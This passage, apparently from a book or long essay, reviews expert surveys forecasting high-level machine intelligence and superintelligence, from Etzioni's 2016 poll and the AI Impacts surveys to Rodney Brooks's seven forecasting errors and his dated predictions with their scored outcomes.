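The AAAI sent Etzioni's survey to 193 of its fellows, whom it elects for significant contributions to the field, usually over at least ten years. Etzioni quoted the earlier of Bostrom's two definitions of superintelligence and asked one question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows (41%) replied. Walsh says they included Geoffrey Hinton, Edward Feigenbaum, Rodney Brooks and Peter Norvig.

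| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows together and concluded that superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon" for 74 of the 80 fellows. This is useful evidence about timing, because none of the 80 shared Musk's apparent expectation of superintelligence within ten years, and only six expected it within 25.

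The third category, more than 25 years, is too wide to tell us much more. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* quotes a fellow who wrote, "Way, way, way more than 25 years. Centuries most likely. But not never." That fellow belonged in the same category as someone who expected superintelligence in 2045. A vote at a 2006 Dartmouth conference, which Müller and Bostrom reprint, used a finer scale. Participants voted on when, at the earliest, machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 14 chose 26 to 50 years and 50 chose more than 50 years. On Etzioni's form, all 64 would have been in the same category.

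Etzioni told Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years. But he objected to treating it as urgent. Besides the survey, he had evidence from a contest in which his institute offered $50,000 for a program that could pass an eighth-grade science test. None of the 8,000 teams that competed scored above 60%, even on the multiple-choice questions alone.

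### Dafoe and Russell's reply

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, the Berkeley textbook author on Alexander's list, answered Etzioni in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected mainly that Etzioni had not asked respondents about danger, whereas Bostrom had. More than half of the most-cited authors who answered Bostrom's survey gave at least a 15% chance that HLMI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity.

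The objection is right that Etzioni's survey doesn't support his headline, because the date when someone expects superintelligence doesn't show whether they fear it. The critics' alternative figure is less convincing. More than half of 29 could be as few as 15 people, and "on balance bad" includes outcomes much milder than existential catastrophe, which the group gave an average probability of 8%.

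Etzioni had inferred the fellows' views on danger from their predicted dates by assuming that anything more than 25 years away is too remote to count as a threat. Russell had taken the survey and chosen "more than 25 years". Bostrom expected HLMI later than the respondents to his own survey did. By Etzioni's reasoning, neither man believed that superintelligence was a threat, although both were well known for warning about it. Dafoe and Russell added that the same reasoning would tell people to ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. The comparison shows that a distant danger can still matter, although climate scientists had the advantage of knowing which gases cause the harm.

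They also observed that Etzioni could just as easily have announced that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. The figure is right because 60 of the 80 fellows chose an answer with a date, but "inevitable" is too strong. Etzioni had offered no option for "perhaps", so a fellow who thought superintelligence merely likely had to pick a date or "never".

Some of their other arguments were weaker. They listed Turing, Good, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as people who had pointed to the risks without, to their knowledge, ever calling superintelligence imminent. Good fits poorly on that list, because he had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. They also cited Lord Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.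 One example doesn't show how often such denials are wrong. They had a better answer to Etzioni's complaint that pessimists forget what AI could do for medicine and road safety, replying that an engineer who studies meltdowns has not forgotten about cheap electricity.

Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. His article had quoted an anonymous fellow who called Bostrom a "professional scare monger" and the Donald Trump of AI. Etzioni wrote that he should not have quoted the comparison with Trump, and that Bostrom had accepted his emailed apology. He also saw agreement that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data, and that the media had misrepresented the implications of Bostrom's work. He described his own data as unique, but did not answer the objection that they were data about when superintelligence would arrive. He left the remaining differences to be settled over time.

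### Whether the two surveys conflict

Dafoe and Russell called the two sets of results "entirely consistent", and they were right about the 25-year cutoff, which fell in March 2041, counting from March 2016. At least half of the most-cited authors who gave Bostrom a date thought HLMI would not reach even odds until 2050 or later. Superintelligence as Etzioni defined it could hardly come before HLMI, since an intellect far better than the best humans in practically every field could presumably do most human jobs. These authors must therefore have thought superintelligence by 2041 less likely than not, and would have chosen "more than 25 years" or "never" on Etzioni's form. Many of the others would probably have done the same, because the group's median estimate of the chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI was only 5%.

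Adding the thirty years to 2050 does not make 2080 the even-odds date for superintelligence, because two medians generally can't be added to get the median of the total. Suppose that two delays each have a 60% chance of lasting 10 years and a 40% chance of lasting 100. The median of each is 10 years, but the chance that both are short is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so the median of the total is 110 years rather than 20.

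The median answers on HLMI and on takeoff may also come from different people, and the answers to the two questions may be linked. The AGI group, for instance, gave the earliest date for a 50% chance of HLMI and was also the most confident that superintelligence would follow within thirty years. Müller and Bostrom put the anonymised answers online, so anyone could combine each person's answers, but would still have to guess how that person spread the probability over the years in between.

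A much weaker conclusion does follow. Someone who gave both of the most-cited group's median answers, and thought that the length of the second step didn't depend on the date of the first, would have to give superintelligence at least a 25% chance by 2080 (0.5 × 0.5). This is compatible with Etzioni's results, and would be compatible with many others.

The two surveys agree less on how many respondents answered "never". A quarter of Etzioni's fellows chose it, but only 7 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents, about 4%, said the probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would never reach 50%. Etzioni asked about a more demanding kind of machine, which may explain the gap. The sceptics in the earlier survey are also hard to count, because almost 18% of its respondents ticked a box saying that no method would ever contribute to HLMI. Still, no one would have predicted from the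 earlier figures that a quarter of the fellows would rule out superintelligence. This was Etzioni's most original finding, but neither side gave it much attention.

Walsh thought the responses looked similar if "when do you think we will achieve" meant the date by which a person was 90% sure HLMI would arrive. But Etzioni did not specify how sure the fellows should be, and Walsh doubted that anyone could conclude much from such an ambiguous question with such coarse answers.

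### How far to trust either survey

Etzioni's 80 replies are better evidence than Bostrom's 29 of when eminent researchers expected superintelligence, even though 113 fellows didn't answer. Only Bostrom's 29 replies provide evidence of how dangerous such researchers thought it would be. In a random sample of that size, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way, and this sample was not random because the respondents had chosen to reply. If 15 of them saw a substantial chance of a bad outcome, the share among all hundred people surveyed would be 15% if the 71 nonrespondents all disagreed and 86% if they all agreed. Bostrom's survey is therefore enough to refute the claim that no leading researcher saw a serious danger, but not to establish that most of them did. Later surveys reached hundreds and then thousands of researchers.

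A larger sample would still measure only opinion. In his 2014 World Economic Forum article, Muehlhauser had warned that AI scientists are experts at building practical systems and not at long-term forecasting, where their record was mixed at best. He would have preferred to extrapolate trends, which tends to beat expert judgement, but trends in computing hardware are little help in predicting when someone will find the right algorithms. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they aimed to gauge perceptions rather than obtain well-founded predictions. They nevertheless concluded that the experts thought superintelligence was likely to come "in a few decades". This is a fair summary of the whole sample, but the most-cited authors were much less sure.

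The ten-year period in Etzioni's first option ended in March 2026 without superintelligence, as all 80 fellows who responded had expected. In August 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that his company was "not quite yet" at AGI, a lower bar than superintelligence, though he expected it to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. Lockwood quotes the remarks in a collection of such predictions. The median 10% dates in the earlier survey, 2022 for everyone and 2024 for the most-cited authors, also passed without HLMI, an outcome to which a 10% forecast gives a 90% chance. Many experts remain more cautious than the heads of the laboratories. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of those leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. If superintelligence arrives before March 2041, the six fellows who chose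 10 to 25 years will have been right and the other 74 wrong.

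## The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers and its successors

In 2016, between Etzioni's poll and his article about it, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran a larger survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports machine learning researchers' answers to questions about takeoff and danger as well as dates. Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, and one of her four co-authors was Etzioni's critic Dafoe. Three of the five had posts at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and they thank Bostrom for inspiring the work, so they were hardly neutral. But they had a much better sample than Bostrom did, and their paper became the standard source on what AI researchers expect. Grace calls it the sixteenth "most discussed" paper in the world in 2017 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

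### Design

Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, the two main machine learning conferences. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 of them (21%) replied. The invitation did not mention the subject, because people with strong views on a subject are more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. Respondents were paid for about twelve minutes of their time. A sample of the people who had not replied had more citations on average (4,528 against 2,741) and more years in the field (11.1 against 8.6). This might have mattered if eminent researchers expected different dates, but among those who replied, neither citations nor seniority predicted the answer.

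The survey defined HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about what was feasible, whether or not anyone would adopt it. This definition is much stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, which covered only "most human professions".

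Grace and colleagues turned the answers into one forecast in four steps:

1. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The other half gave its probability by three fixed dates.
2. For each person, a computer fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) as closely as possible to the three points, to give a probability for every future year.
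3. They averaged everyone's curves, year by year.
4. They read the dates off the average curve.

Averaging gives a confident minority a lot of influence over the forecast for early years. If one person in ten were certain of HLMI within nine years and the other nine ruled it out, the average would be 10%. The published forecast also gave HLMI a 10% chance within nine years, by 2025. But among respondents who gave years, the median date for a 10% chance was fifteen years away, and among those who gave probabilities, the median chance within ten years was 1%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

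### The dates

The combined forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 45 years, by 2061. A smaller group of respondents was asked about "full automation of labor", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance within 20 years, and it did not reach 50% until 122 years, in 2138.

Individual forecasts differed widely, and they varied more with where respondents had studied than with how eminent they were. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with one from North America. For China and the United States alone, the figures were 28 and 76. Many of the Asian graduates now worked elsewhere, so the two groups attended the same conferences and presumably read the same papers. Grace and colleagues report the gap without explaining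 it. The gap almost disappears for truck driving, which both groups expected machines to master in a little over ten years.

### Asking the same thing in different words

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answers before any curve-fitting. The first three columns of figures come from respondents who gave years, and the last three from respondents who gave probabilities.

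| Machines could replace | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance in 10 years | Chance in 20 years | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck drivers | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| AI researchers | 25 | 50 | 100 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| People at every task (HLMI) | 15 | 40 | 100 | 1% | 10% | 30% (in 40 years) |
| People in every occupation | 50 | 90 | 200 | 0% | 0.01% | 3% |

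The two halves of each row describe the same belief, so they should agree, but for HLMI they don't. People who named years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, while people who named probabilities gave it only a 30% chance by then. A regression in the paper suggests that naming years brought a person's 50% date about 29% closer, which would turn 56 years into 40, though the estimate is imprecise. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which kind of question produces better forecasts, so they averaged the two.

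The gap between tasks and occupations is larger and harder to justify. An occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation, so full automation can't come after HLMI. Yet respondents put full automation 50 years later than HLMI in the table, and 77 years later in the combined forecasts. They gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, and full automation a 0.01% chance. They also expected machines to be able to do every task ten years before they could do AI research, which is one of those tasks.

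The order of the questions may partly explain the difference. People asked about full automation had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may have made them less ready to agree that machines could do everything. People asked about "every task" had not been given such a list and may have pictured something easier.

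All this suggests that most respondents had no settled belief about HLMI and worked one out when asked. A third of them said they had thought about the date only a little or very little. More than half guessed that they did "not much" disagree with the typical AI researcher, though their answers were spread over many decades. Opinions about truck driving were firmer, since both kinds of question gave 50% at ten years and respondents on different continents agreed. So 2061 is a poor guide to what any individual researcher believed, and it leaves out the occupation answers. AI Impacts later described its own habit of omitting those answers as biased, in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*.

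### Takeoff and danger

Respondents also estimated the chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions two years and thirty years after HLMI. The median was 10% for two years, with the middle half of answers between 1% and 25%, and 50% for thirty years. The question also covered machines that were only "vastly cheaper" than people, so these figures may overstate how many respondents expected a superintelligence. Another question described an argument close to Good's, in which AI systems that do nearly all research make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of the respondents, 29% thought the argument more likely than not to be broadly correct, while half thought this unlikely or quite unlikely.

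When asked about the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the median respondent gave a 20% chance to an "extremely good" outcome, 25% to a good one, 10% to a bad one and 5% to an "extremely bad" one. The survey's example of an extremely bad outcome was human extinction. A 5% chance of something like extinction is high compared with any other technology. But AI Impacts cautioned that people use small probabilities carelessly, and nobody can check such an estimate against past cases.

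The questionnaire also included an extract from Russell's argument that highly advanced AI might pose a risk. About 70% of respondents said the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but only 5% put the problem among the most important in the field, and 63% said working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems. Most respondents accepted that the problem was real and thought it could wait, which is much closer to Ng's view than to Etzioni's headline. Even so, 48% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority than it had, and only 12% wanted a lower one.

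### Walsh's survey and the 2019 follow-up

Early in 2017, Walsh put an almost identical question about HLMI to AI researchers, roboticists and readers of an online news article about AI. The median date for a 50% chance was 2061 among the AI researchers and 2065 among the roboticists. The comparable median among the machine learning researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues was 2057, so the answers varied little by technical field. The median among the readers was 2039. They had chosen to read about AI, so they don't represent the general public. Still, their answers fit the complaint by Ng and others that people outside the field thought the machines were closer than people inside it did.

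Baobao Zhang, another of the 2016 authors, ran a follow-up survey with new colleagues in late 2019, published as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They relaxed the definition of HLMI to "every or almost every task" people can currently do, but the combined forecast still didn't reach 50% until 2060. They also re-surveyed some of the 2016 respondents, whose date moved from 2062 to 2076. This group was too small for the change to be statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that anyone had become more sceptical, but it does count against the idea that AlphaGo Zero and GPT-2 had alarmed researchers. The researchers did bring forward their dates for several nearer milestones, so they saw the progress but did not think it meant HLMI was closer. Their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%.

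### Forecasts that have come due

The 2016 respondents also forecast when 32 narrower milestones would become feasible, and gave 20 of them at least an even chance within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. A milestone counted as "feasible" when one of the best-funded laboratories could reach it in under a year if it chose to. The dates below add the forecast number of years to mid-2016.

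| Milestone | 50% date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | Early 2020 | In July 2019 Carnegie Mellon and Facebook announced Pluribus, which had beaten professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | Early 2022 | Missed; in October 2024 the start-up Physical Intelligence showed a robot that could fold laundry, but slowly |
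| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | Early 2025 | In March 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | Early 2026 | In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top grade in the Advanced Placement US history exam, which includes essays |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | In November 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 paper, where the best human scored 90 |

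Researchers were about right on poker, too optimistic about robots folding laundry, and far too cautious about mathematics. They had given AI a 50% chance of succeeding at one mathematics contest within 34 years, and it took fewer than ten. Five milestones are too few to measure anyone's accuracy, however, and even a well-judged set of 50% dates would turn out too late about half the time.

Some of the milestones are hard to score. Respondents expected a program to beat the best human at the strategy game StarCraft II at least half the time by the middle of 2022. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players in October 2019. On a strict reading, it never reached the milestone, because it wasn't better than the very best players and didn't meet the questionnaire's requirement to play from a video of the screen.

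One forecast still open is for a program that "routinely and autonomously" proves theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals, and also generates the theorems itself. The 2016 forecast put this in late 2059. By 2023 respondents to a later survey put it 22 years away, according to VentureBeat, or about 2045. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites the collection. OpenAI warned that results without a computer-checked proof could contain errors, and journals have not had time to judge them. If many hold up, the 2016 forecast will have been about three decades too late.

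### How the date moved

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024, keeping almost all of the 2016 questions. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) went to authors at the same two conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which drew on six publication venues.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation | Gap in years |
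|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| Mid-2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The forecast date for HLMI barely moved between the 2016 survey, which put it 45 years away, and the 2022 survey, which put it at 2060 (AI Impacts first gave the 2022 date as 2059). Little more than a year later, the next survey put it at 2047. OpenAI released ChatGPT between those two surveys. The later survey's wider sample may account for some of the change, but the survey after that used the same six venues, and the date came forward by another five years, to 2042, which was 18 years away at the end of 2024.

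The contradiction between the answers about tasks and occupations has appeared in every repeat of the survey and has confused readers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites a gap of more than 69 years but attaches it to Müller and Bostrom's older and easier definition of HLMI. Anyone who quotes 2042 as the experts' date should also explain why it isn't 2098, since the same survey gives that later date for something that logically can't happen later.

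AI Impacts released the latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It calls the survey the largest of its kind at the time, although its own 2023 survey had more respondents. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the method. Invitations went to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% of the recipients replied, half the rate of 2016. People at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues that supplied the addresses. The answers were 21 months old when they were published.

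In the same survey, respondents gave a median probability of 10% that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. The average was 18%, because a quarter of them answered 25% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* had objected to the 2023 version of this question, arguing that its framing promotes the idea it asks about. This worry is reasonable, since the 2016 survey showed that wording affected answers. It applies less to the older question, which listed good outcomes alongside bad ones and still produced a median of 5% for the worst outcome in both 2016 and 2022.

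The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, gets later dates. It runs *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a group of computer scientists, economists and other specialists who answer questions every month. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, defines AGI as a system better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median expert's date was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. An expert who gave both median answers would reach a 50% chance overall only after 2050, because of the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century.

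The panel expects AGI at least eight years after the AI Impacts date for HLMI, even though its AGI doesn't have to fold laundry or perform surgery and so would seem likely to arrive first. The two groups consist of different experts, but the wording of the question may also matter. The institute asks about occupations, and in every AI Impacts survey, respondents have given dates decades later when asked about occupations.

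A later poll that defined AGI more loosely got much earlier answers. In early October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. It described AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said that AGI already exists, and another 24% expected it within two years. Only about 13% thought superintelligence might take more than 25 years, compared with two-thirds of the fellows Etzioni surveyed. The sample is too small to be treated as the view of the field. 52% of respondents said that AGI still needs a fundamental breakthrough, so people who expect AGI soon don't always have faith in current methods.

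Researchers' views also vary with where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading laboratories. If that holds more widely, surveys that miss the laboratories' staff will tend to produce later forecasts. Those staff see unpublished systems first, and they also work for companies that gain when investors believe the date is close.

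## Rodney Brooks's list of forecasting errors and his dated predictions

In September 2017, Rodney Brooks, one of the fellows who had answered Etzioni, explained why he thought other people's forecasts were wrong. A few months later he made his own. The machine learning researchers in these surveys gave their dates anonymously, but Brooks put his name to his forecasts and promised to score them in public every year until 2050.

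Brooks is a roboticist who joined MIT's faculty in 1984, ran its AI laboratory from 1997 to 2003, and ran the larger laboratory that replaced it until 2007 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). He also co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster in 2011, iRobot sent six robots to Japan, where operators used them to open doors and read dials in buildings too radioactive for people to stay in. Brooks uses the episode in *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto* to show how simple the AI in a working robot has to be. These robots could build maps and retrace their path when they lost contact, but do little else. He worried that people in debates about superintelligence saw him as an "old fuddy-duddy" who didn't get it.

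### The seven errors

Brooks (2017) opens his September blog essay with a news story claiming that robots would cut the number of American grounds workers from a million to 50,000 within 10 to 20 years. He asked how many robots were doing that work at the time and answered zero. He blamed such forecasts on seven errors, which the essay's title calls deadly sins.

The first error on Brooks's list is to overestimate what a technology will do soon and underestimate what it will do eventually, a tendency that the futurist Roy Amara had turned into an adage. Brooks's example is GPS. The American military began launching the satellites in 1978 to help it aim bombs, first used them in combat in 1991, and nearly cancelled the programme several times because it kept falling short. GPS now helps synchronise the electricity grid and helps farmers decide which seed to plant where. Brooks thought people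 had overestimated AI in the 1960s and 1980s and were doing so again, but were probably underestimating its long-term effects.

Brooks calls the second error "imagining magic." He gives the example of Isaac Newton being handed an iPhone. Newton would see it glow, play church music and display his own annotated copy of the *Principia*, but he couldn't explain how it worked or tell what its limits were. He might expect it to run forever, as a prism does, or to turn lead into gold. Brooks thinks people who discuss machines far beyond present technology are in the same position, and that they go wrong when they assume the machines have no limits because they don't know what the limits are.

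Two more errors concern machines that already exist. When a person tells us that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume that they also know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and that nobody can eat one. An image-labelling program of 2017 could produce the same caption without knowing any of this. Brooks calls the mistake of assuming that it does know "confusing performance with competence". Words that carry many meanings at once, which Marvin Minsky called "suitcase words", make the confusion worse. Learning to use chopsticks is very different from learning a tune, and "machine learning" is different again. AlphaGo "played" Go without any idea of what a game is, and it would have failed if the rules had changed slightly.

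One reader objected that AlphaGo Zero had learned Go in three days, so a change in the rules hardly mattered. Brooks replied that such programs still don't learn as people do, and that anyone who assumes they do will misjudge them. He was right about the learning, but the reader also had a point, because a program that can master a new game in days is formidable even if its engineers have to restart training each time.

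The fifth error on Brooks's list is a misplaced faith in exponential growth. He illustrates it with a table he used to show his laboratory's sponsors. The table showed that the storage in a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate, the 2017 model would have held about 160,000 gigabytes. The best iPhone of 2017 held 256, because 160 was enough for almost anyone's music collection and customers stopped asking for more.

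The sixth error is the Hollywood scenario, in which one thing changes and the rest of the world stays the same. In *Blade Runner*, a detective uses a pay phone to call a robot that is almost indistinguishable from a human. Brooks thinks warnings about superintelligence make the same mistake. He writes that less intelligent, less belligerent machines would come long before a malevolent superintelligence, with "really grumpy" ones before those, and that people would adapt to each in turn.

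Finally, forecasters misjudge the speed of deployment. Facebook can release new code almost hourly at next to no cost, but hardware stays in use for decades. The US Air Force was still flying B-52 bombers that entered service in the early 1960s. On the day Brooks wrote this part of the essay, Tesla was advertising for technicians to maintain factory controllers of a type introduced in 1968 to replace electrical relays. A van drove itself for 20 kilometres along a German motorway in 1987, and thirty years later self-driving cars were still not in general use.

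### What the errors leave open

Brooks marked each error with the ideas it damages most: AGI, the singularity, machines with the wrong values, and machines that hate people. Very little of the list bears on whether superintelligence is possible. Amara's adage, the Frisbee example and the suitcase words are about timing, since they are reasons to think that AI is further from human ability than it looks. Slow deployment is also about timing, but only of a machine's effects on the world, since a laboratory could build a superintelligence before any factory had installed one. The Hollywood argument is about takeoff and danger. The points about magic and exponential growth do bear on possibility, because some limit might stop machines short of superintelligence. But Brooks doesn't say where the limit is or place it near the human level.

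Brooks had no doubt that AGI was "possible in principle", and told a reader that people are themselves machines, made of biomolecules. But he thought humans might not be clever enough to work out how to build it, and he put it "far, far further away" than many pundits did. Part of his evidence was the slow progress in simulating the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists had known for about thirty years how its 302 neurons connect, but a project to simulate the animal was not yet halfway done. He suggested that uploading a human mind to a computer was a couple of centuries away. The worm evidence counts only against copying brains, which Bostrom did not consider the most plausible route to superintelligence.

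Brooks was more skeptical of superintelligence than of AGI, and told another reader that there was no evidence at all that superintelligence was possible. The two views are consistent, since the existence of people proves only that human-level intelligence is possible. But he gave no reason to think that nothing could be more intelligent than humans, and programs had already surpassed them in chess and Go.

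### Can anyone refute a claim about unlimited AI?

People kept telling Brooks that he didn't understand how powerful AGI would be. He replied that this was not an argument, and that claims about a magical technology are articles of faith because nothing could refute them. He was right about people who answer every proposed obstacle by saying that a superintelligence would find a way around it, since no evidence could count against their claim. Brooks heard something like this in a talk on AI by the writer Sam Harris, which he said contained six fundamental errors, including magic and a Hollywood plot.

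The best reply is that the case for danger doesn't require a machine without limits. Good's argument requires only a machine that is better than people at designing machines, and Bostrom's requires only a machine that people can't stop. Critics can challenge specific claims in both arguments, for example by showing that each improvement is harder to achieve than the last.

Brooks's readers made such an argument in the comments. He had called it "just plain dumb" to imagine a program that could subvert human society to make paper clips without understanding the problems it was causing. A reader answered that a program could know how to reach a goal without knowing how to keep people alive and happy. Brooks replied that a machine would have to understand what people want before it could trick them into giving up their resources. The reader conceded this, but pointed out that understanding what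 people want gives a machine no reason to care about it. The exchange ended there, and the reader had the better argument. That last point is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which involves no magic.

Brooks gave a better answer when another reader said that similar arguments could dismiss global warming. He replied that there were data for global warming and none for superintelligence, and that people who take every imaginable horror seriously will be frozen by fear. Asking for evidence is reasonable, although the only conclusive evidence would be the machine itself. He also observed that people had lived with horses for thousands of years without a single theorem about them, though horses are stronger than people and have desires of their own. This was less persuasive, because horses have never been smarter than people.

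### Do exponential trends stop?

Brooks lists three reasons why an exponential trend can fail: it reaches a physical limit, customers stop wanting more, or it was never exponential. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, was reaching a physical limit, and customers had stopped wanting more storage on iPods. He thought progress in AI had never been exponential. Deep learning took thirty years to succeed and nobody predicted its success, so he regarded it as an isolated event. More such events might follow, but no law determines how often. In *The Myth Buster*, a later interview with Newsweek, he returned to physical limits, saying that exponentials "can't operate forever because you'd eat up the universe ultimately".

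All exponential trends stop, but when they stop matters a great deal. Gordon Moore had four data points in 1965 and extrapolated them for ten years. By Brooks's own account, the trend lasted for fifty, although the doubling slowed. Someone who said in 1975 that it had to end would have been right, but it continued for about forty more years. A trend in machine intelligence could also pass the human level before flattening, which would still produce a superintelligence. And 160 gigabytes is enough music for most people, but it is hard to say how much intelligence would be enough for a company or an army.

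Brooks's third reason is harder to answer. There was no agreed measure of general machine intelligence in 2017, so people who spoke of its exponential growth had no measurements to extrapolate from. But Good's argument requires only that machines be able to design better machines without the gains running out.

### Predictions with dates

On 1 January 2018 Brooks (2018), in *My Dated Predictions*, made forecasts about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight. He did so, according to his *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, because the press and public thought that all sorts of things they feared or wanted were imminent, from the end of truck driving jobs to a haven on Mars. The predictions take three forms, and some combine the first two:

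- NET, "no earlier than": it will not happen before the given year.
- BY: it will happen by the given year.
- NIML, "not in my lifetime": it will not happen before 2050, just after his 95th birthday.

Fourteen of Brooks's dated predictions concern AI and robotics. Four of these were about how academics, journalists and investors would view the limits of deep learning, and the table gives the other ten. The verdicts come from *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) and from his latest assessment, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, posted on 26 July 2026.

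| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's verdict by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Happened in 2023: large language models |
| Press and researchers stop using the Turing test and Asimov's laws of robotics to measure progress | NET 2022 | Happened |
| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context and avoids repeated patterns | Laboratory NET 2023; deployed 2025 | "I was too optimistic" |
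| A robot that helps the elderly with several physical tasks | NET 2028 | Right, called early; really "much, much further away" |
| A robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | Laboratory NET 2025; deployed NET 2028 | Right, called early; no plausible demonstration yet |
| A robot that can get around almost any American home | Laboratory NET 2026; expensive product NET 2030; affordable product NET 2035 | No laboratory demonstration yet; product dates "in real danger" |
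| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open; progress on hands with fingers "very slow" |
| An AI system with an ongoing existence, at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Open |
| A robot that understands its own existence, or people, as a six-year-old does | NIML | Open |

None of these predictions mentions superintelligence, but the last three suggest that Brooks considered it remote. If a robot can't match a dog before 2048, a machine that surpasses people at everything seems further off still. This reasoning assumes that machines will acquire abilities in roughly the order that animals did, and so far they haven't. Among the milestones in the 2016 survey, programs succeeded at contest mathematics decades earlier than forecast, while robots failed to fold laundry by the forecast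 date. A machine might help to design its successors without being able to do what a dog can.

### How Brooks marks himself

Brooks concluded in January 2026 that his predictions had held up "pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic overall. That assessment is fair for robotics. In July he wrote that nobody had reliably demonstrated a robot doing even one task in caring for the elderly, such as getting someone out of bed. He was also right about electric cars. In 2018 he offended some people by saying that electric models would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. In 2025 their share was below 8.5%.

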